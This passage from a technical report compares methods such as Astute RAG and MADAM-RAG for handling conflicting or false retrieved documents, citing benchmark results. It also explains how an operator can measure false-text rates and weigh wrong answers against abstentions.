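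### Adding memory as one more source

RobustRAG makes almost no use of the model's memory, which makes sense for questions about last week's news but wastes knowledge on most others. Astute RAG treats memory as another source to compare with the retrieved passages. The model first writes a short passage from memory, or none if it has no reliable knowledge. Each passage is labeled as coming from memory or from the search. The model then groups the passages that agree with each other and sets aside the irrelevant ones. It proposes an answer for each group, compares how reliable the groups seem, and picks one answer.

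In one published example, the question was who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. The model wrote a passage from memory that named Zachary Levi, and one retrieved page supported that. Four other pages named Jason Lee, and the remaining five were irrelevant. The model correctly chose Jason Lee. A rule that accepted the answer from memory whenever any one page agreed with it would have chosen Levi.

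| Model | No retrieval | Ordinary RAG | Astute RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.5% | 55.5% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.3% | 53.7% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-Large | 51.1% | 54.7% | 59.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 40.2% | 48.3% | 51.3% |

With Claude, the method gained 6.2 points over ordinary RAG, about two-thirds of the nine points that always choosing correctly between memory and retrieval would add. When the two conflicted, it chose correctly about 80% of the time. Wang and colleagues report an extra cost of less than 5%, because in the method's basic form the model sorts and answers in a single request. Few methods for choosing between memory and text gain this much for so little extra cost. The test used real search results, so the share of bad passages is realistic.

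The gain was smaller for Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, which fits the pattern of small models benefiting less from reasoning about their sources. The researchers also tested a worst case in which every passage was unhelpful. Ordinary RAG scored more than 50 points below the model answering from memory alone, while Astute RAG nearly matched the memory-only score. Those passages lacked the answer but did not necessarily support a wrong one, so the result is better evidence about distraction than about false text. On the mayoral election, the model has no relevant memory, so Astute RAG can only compare the pages with each other.

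### Weighing sources instead of counting them

A person who read conflicting reports of the election would probably trust the town's own website over several blogs. The arithmetic supports this, up to a point. Suppose there are two candidates, one source that is right 95% of the time names the first, and two sources that are each right 70% of the time name the second. If their errors are independent, the odds are

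$$0.95 \times 0.3^2 \;:\; 0.05 \times 0.7^2 \;\approx\; 3.5 : 1$$

in favour of the better source. Three weaker sources would reduce the odds to 1.5 to 1, and a fourth would tip them the other way. But if the weaker sources all copied one report, they count as a single source, and the better one leads by about 8 to 1 however many copies there are. A system that only counts passages would get this wrong.

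Models don't seem to weigh sources in this way unprompted. Augenstein reports that whether a passage referred to outside sources had little connection with how much models used it. Models probably use fact-checking pages more because the language is direct, not because of who published them. Telling the model where a passage comes from may help a little. In the Astute RAG experiments, removing the labels that separated memory from search results lowered the score from 59.2% to 58.6%. Those labels don't name a publisher, though, so the result doesn't show how a model would use a site's reputation.

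Reliable ratings of sources are also scarce. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* checked the origin of each passage against published lists of questionable, conspiracy and satire sites, and could not classify 26% of the passages. Xiang and colleagues do not use dates or search rank as evidence, because an attacker can manipulate both. The operator of a private collection is in a better position because it can record who wrote each document, who may edit it and which version is current.

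### When several answers are right

When a question has more than one correct answer, a model should give all of them, not just the best-supported one. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a test that includes such questions. One is about Michael Jordan's year of birth. Some documents give 1963 for the basketball player, another gives 1956 for a professor of the same name, and a false one gives 1998. A good response gives 1963 and 1956, says which man was born in each year, and leaves out 1998.

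RAMDocs has 500 questions, with an average of 2.2 valid answers and 5.5 documents each. One to three documents support each valid answer. For each question, the researchers added at most two documents in which a false answer replaced a valid one, and at most two irrelevant documents. A response counts as correct only if it contains every valid answer and no false one.

The same paper proposes MADAM-RAG, in which a separate copy of the model answers from each document. Another copy summarises the answers and explains which ones seem to describe different people and which seem unsupported. The copies that gave the answers then read this summary and may revise them, for up to three rounds.

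| Method on RAMDocs | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 5.8% | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| All documents in one prompt | 32.6% | 20.6% | 25.0% |
| Astute RAG | 31.8% | 20.8% | 13.0% |
| MADAM-RAG | 34.4% | 26.4% | 28.0% |

Astute RAG nearly halved GPT-4o mini's score, presumably because it keeps one group of passages and drops the rest. MADAM-RAG did best but still failed on about two-thirds of the questions or more. With 5.5 documents, its three rounds take about 20 requests, although it stops early if no copy changes its answer. For Llama, it raised the score by only 1.8 points, or nine questions.

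The researchers started with 200 questions that each had two valid answers, with one document supporting each answer. As they added one to three documents that supported the same false answer, accuracy fell by 46% for both the single prompt and Astute RAG. MADAM-RAG's accuracy also fell but stayed higher than theirs.

Some conflicts disappear when the system reads more of each page. Search excerpts in *DRAGged into Conflicts* gave 1933, 1937 and 1955 as the year Toyota "first" appeared, and the full articles showed that these dates referred to different events in the company's history. Reading longer passages takes less compute than a debate, so it is probably worth trying first.

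### What an operator should measure

An operator first needs an estimate of $p$ for its own documents. Suppose it draws 500 questions from its logs, checks the text the system retrieved for each, and finds five false texts. The best estimate is 1% false, with a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 2.3%. The operator can then choose plain prompting if the warning helps only when more than 6.3% of texts are false, as on RedditQA, but the estimate is too imprecise if the threshold is near 2%, as on PopQA. The checker should record stale, out-of-scope and insufficient texts separately from false ones, because they need different remedies.

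Five false texts are too few to show how the model behaves when it reads one. For a better estimate, the operator can make false copies of a few hundred of its own documents, ask each question once with the true version and once with the false one, and weight the two results by the share of false text in the logs. Edited documents may be easier or harder to catch than real mistakes, so the five real texts are worth keeping as a small separate test. If the system retrieves several passages, the test should vary their order, since the models in MisleadQA favoured whichever came first.

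The operator should count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately for true and false text, and note how many of the wrong answers repeat the false text. A closed-book run on the same questions shows which ones the model could have answered from memory. A single accuracy figure is not enough, because it doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. With out-of-scope text, for example, the instruction that Wang and colleagues tested in MisleadQA cut wrong answers of all kinds by 15.9 points on questions whose answers the models already knew, but raised abstentions by 65.7 points.

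If a wrong answer does harm $W$ and an abstention does harm $B$, the instruction prevents $0.159\,W$ per question and adds $0.657\,B$, so it is an improvement only when a wrong answer is more than about four times as harmful as an abstention. A pharmacist's reference tool would probably meet that condition, but a trivia app would not. The calculation also has to include the true texts, which will usually be the large majority and where the instruction also lowered accuracy. A new model, prompt or document collection can change any of these rates, so the operator has to repeat the test after each change.
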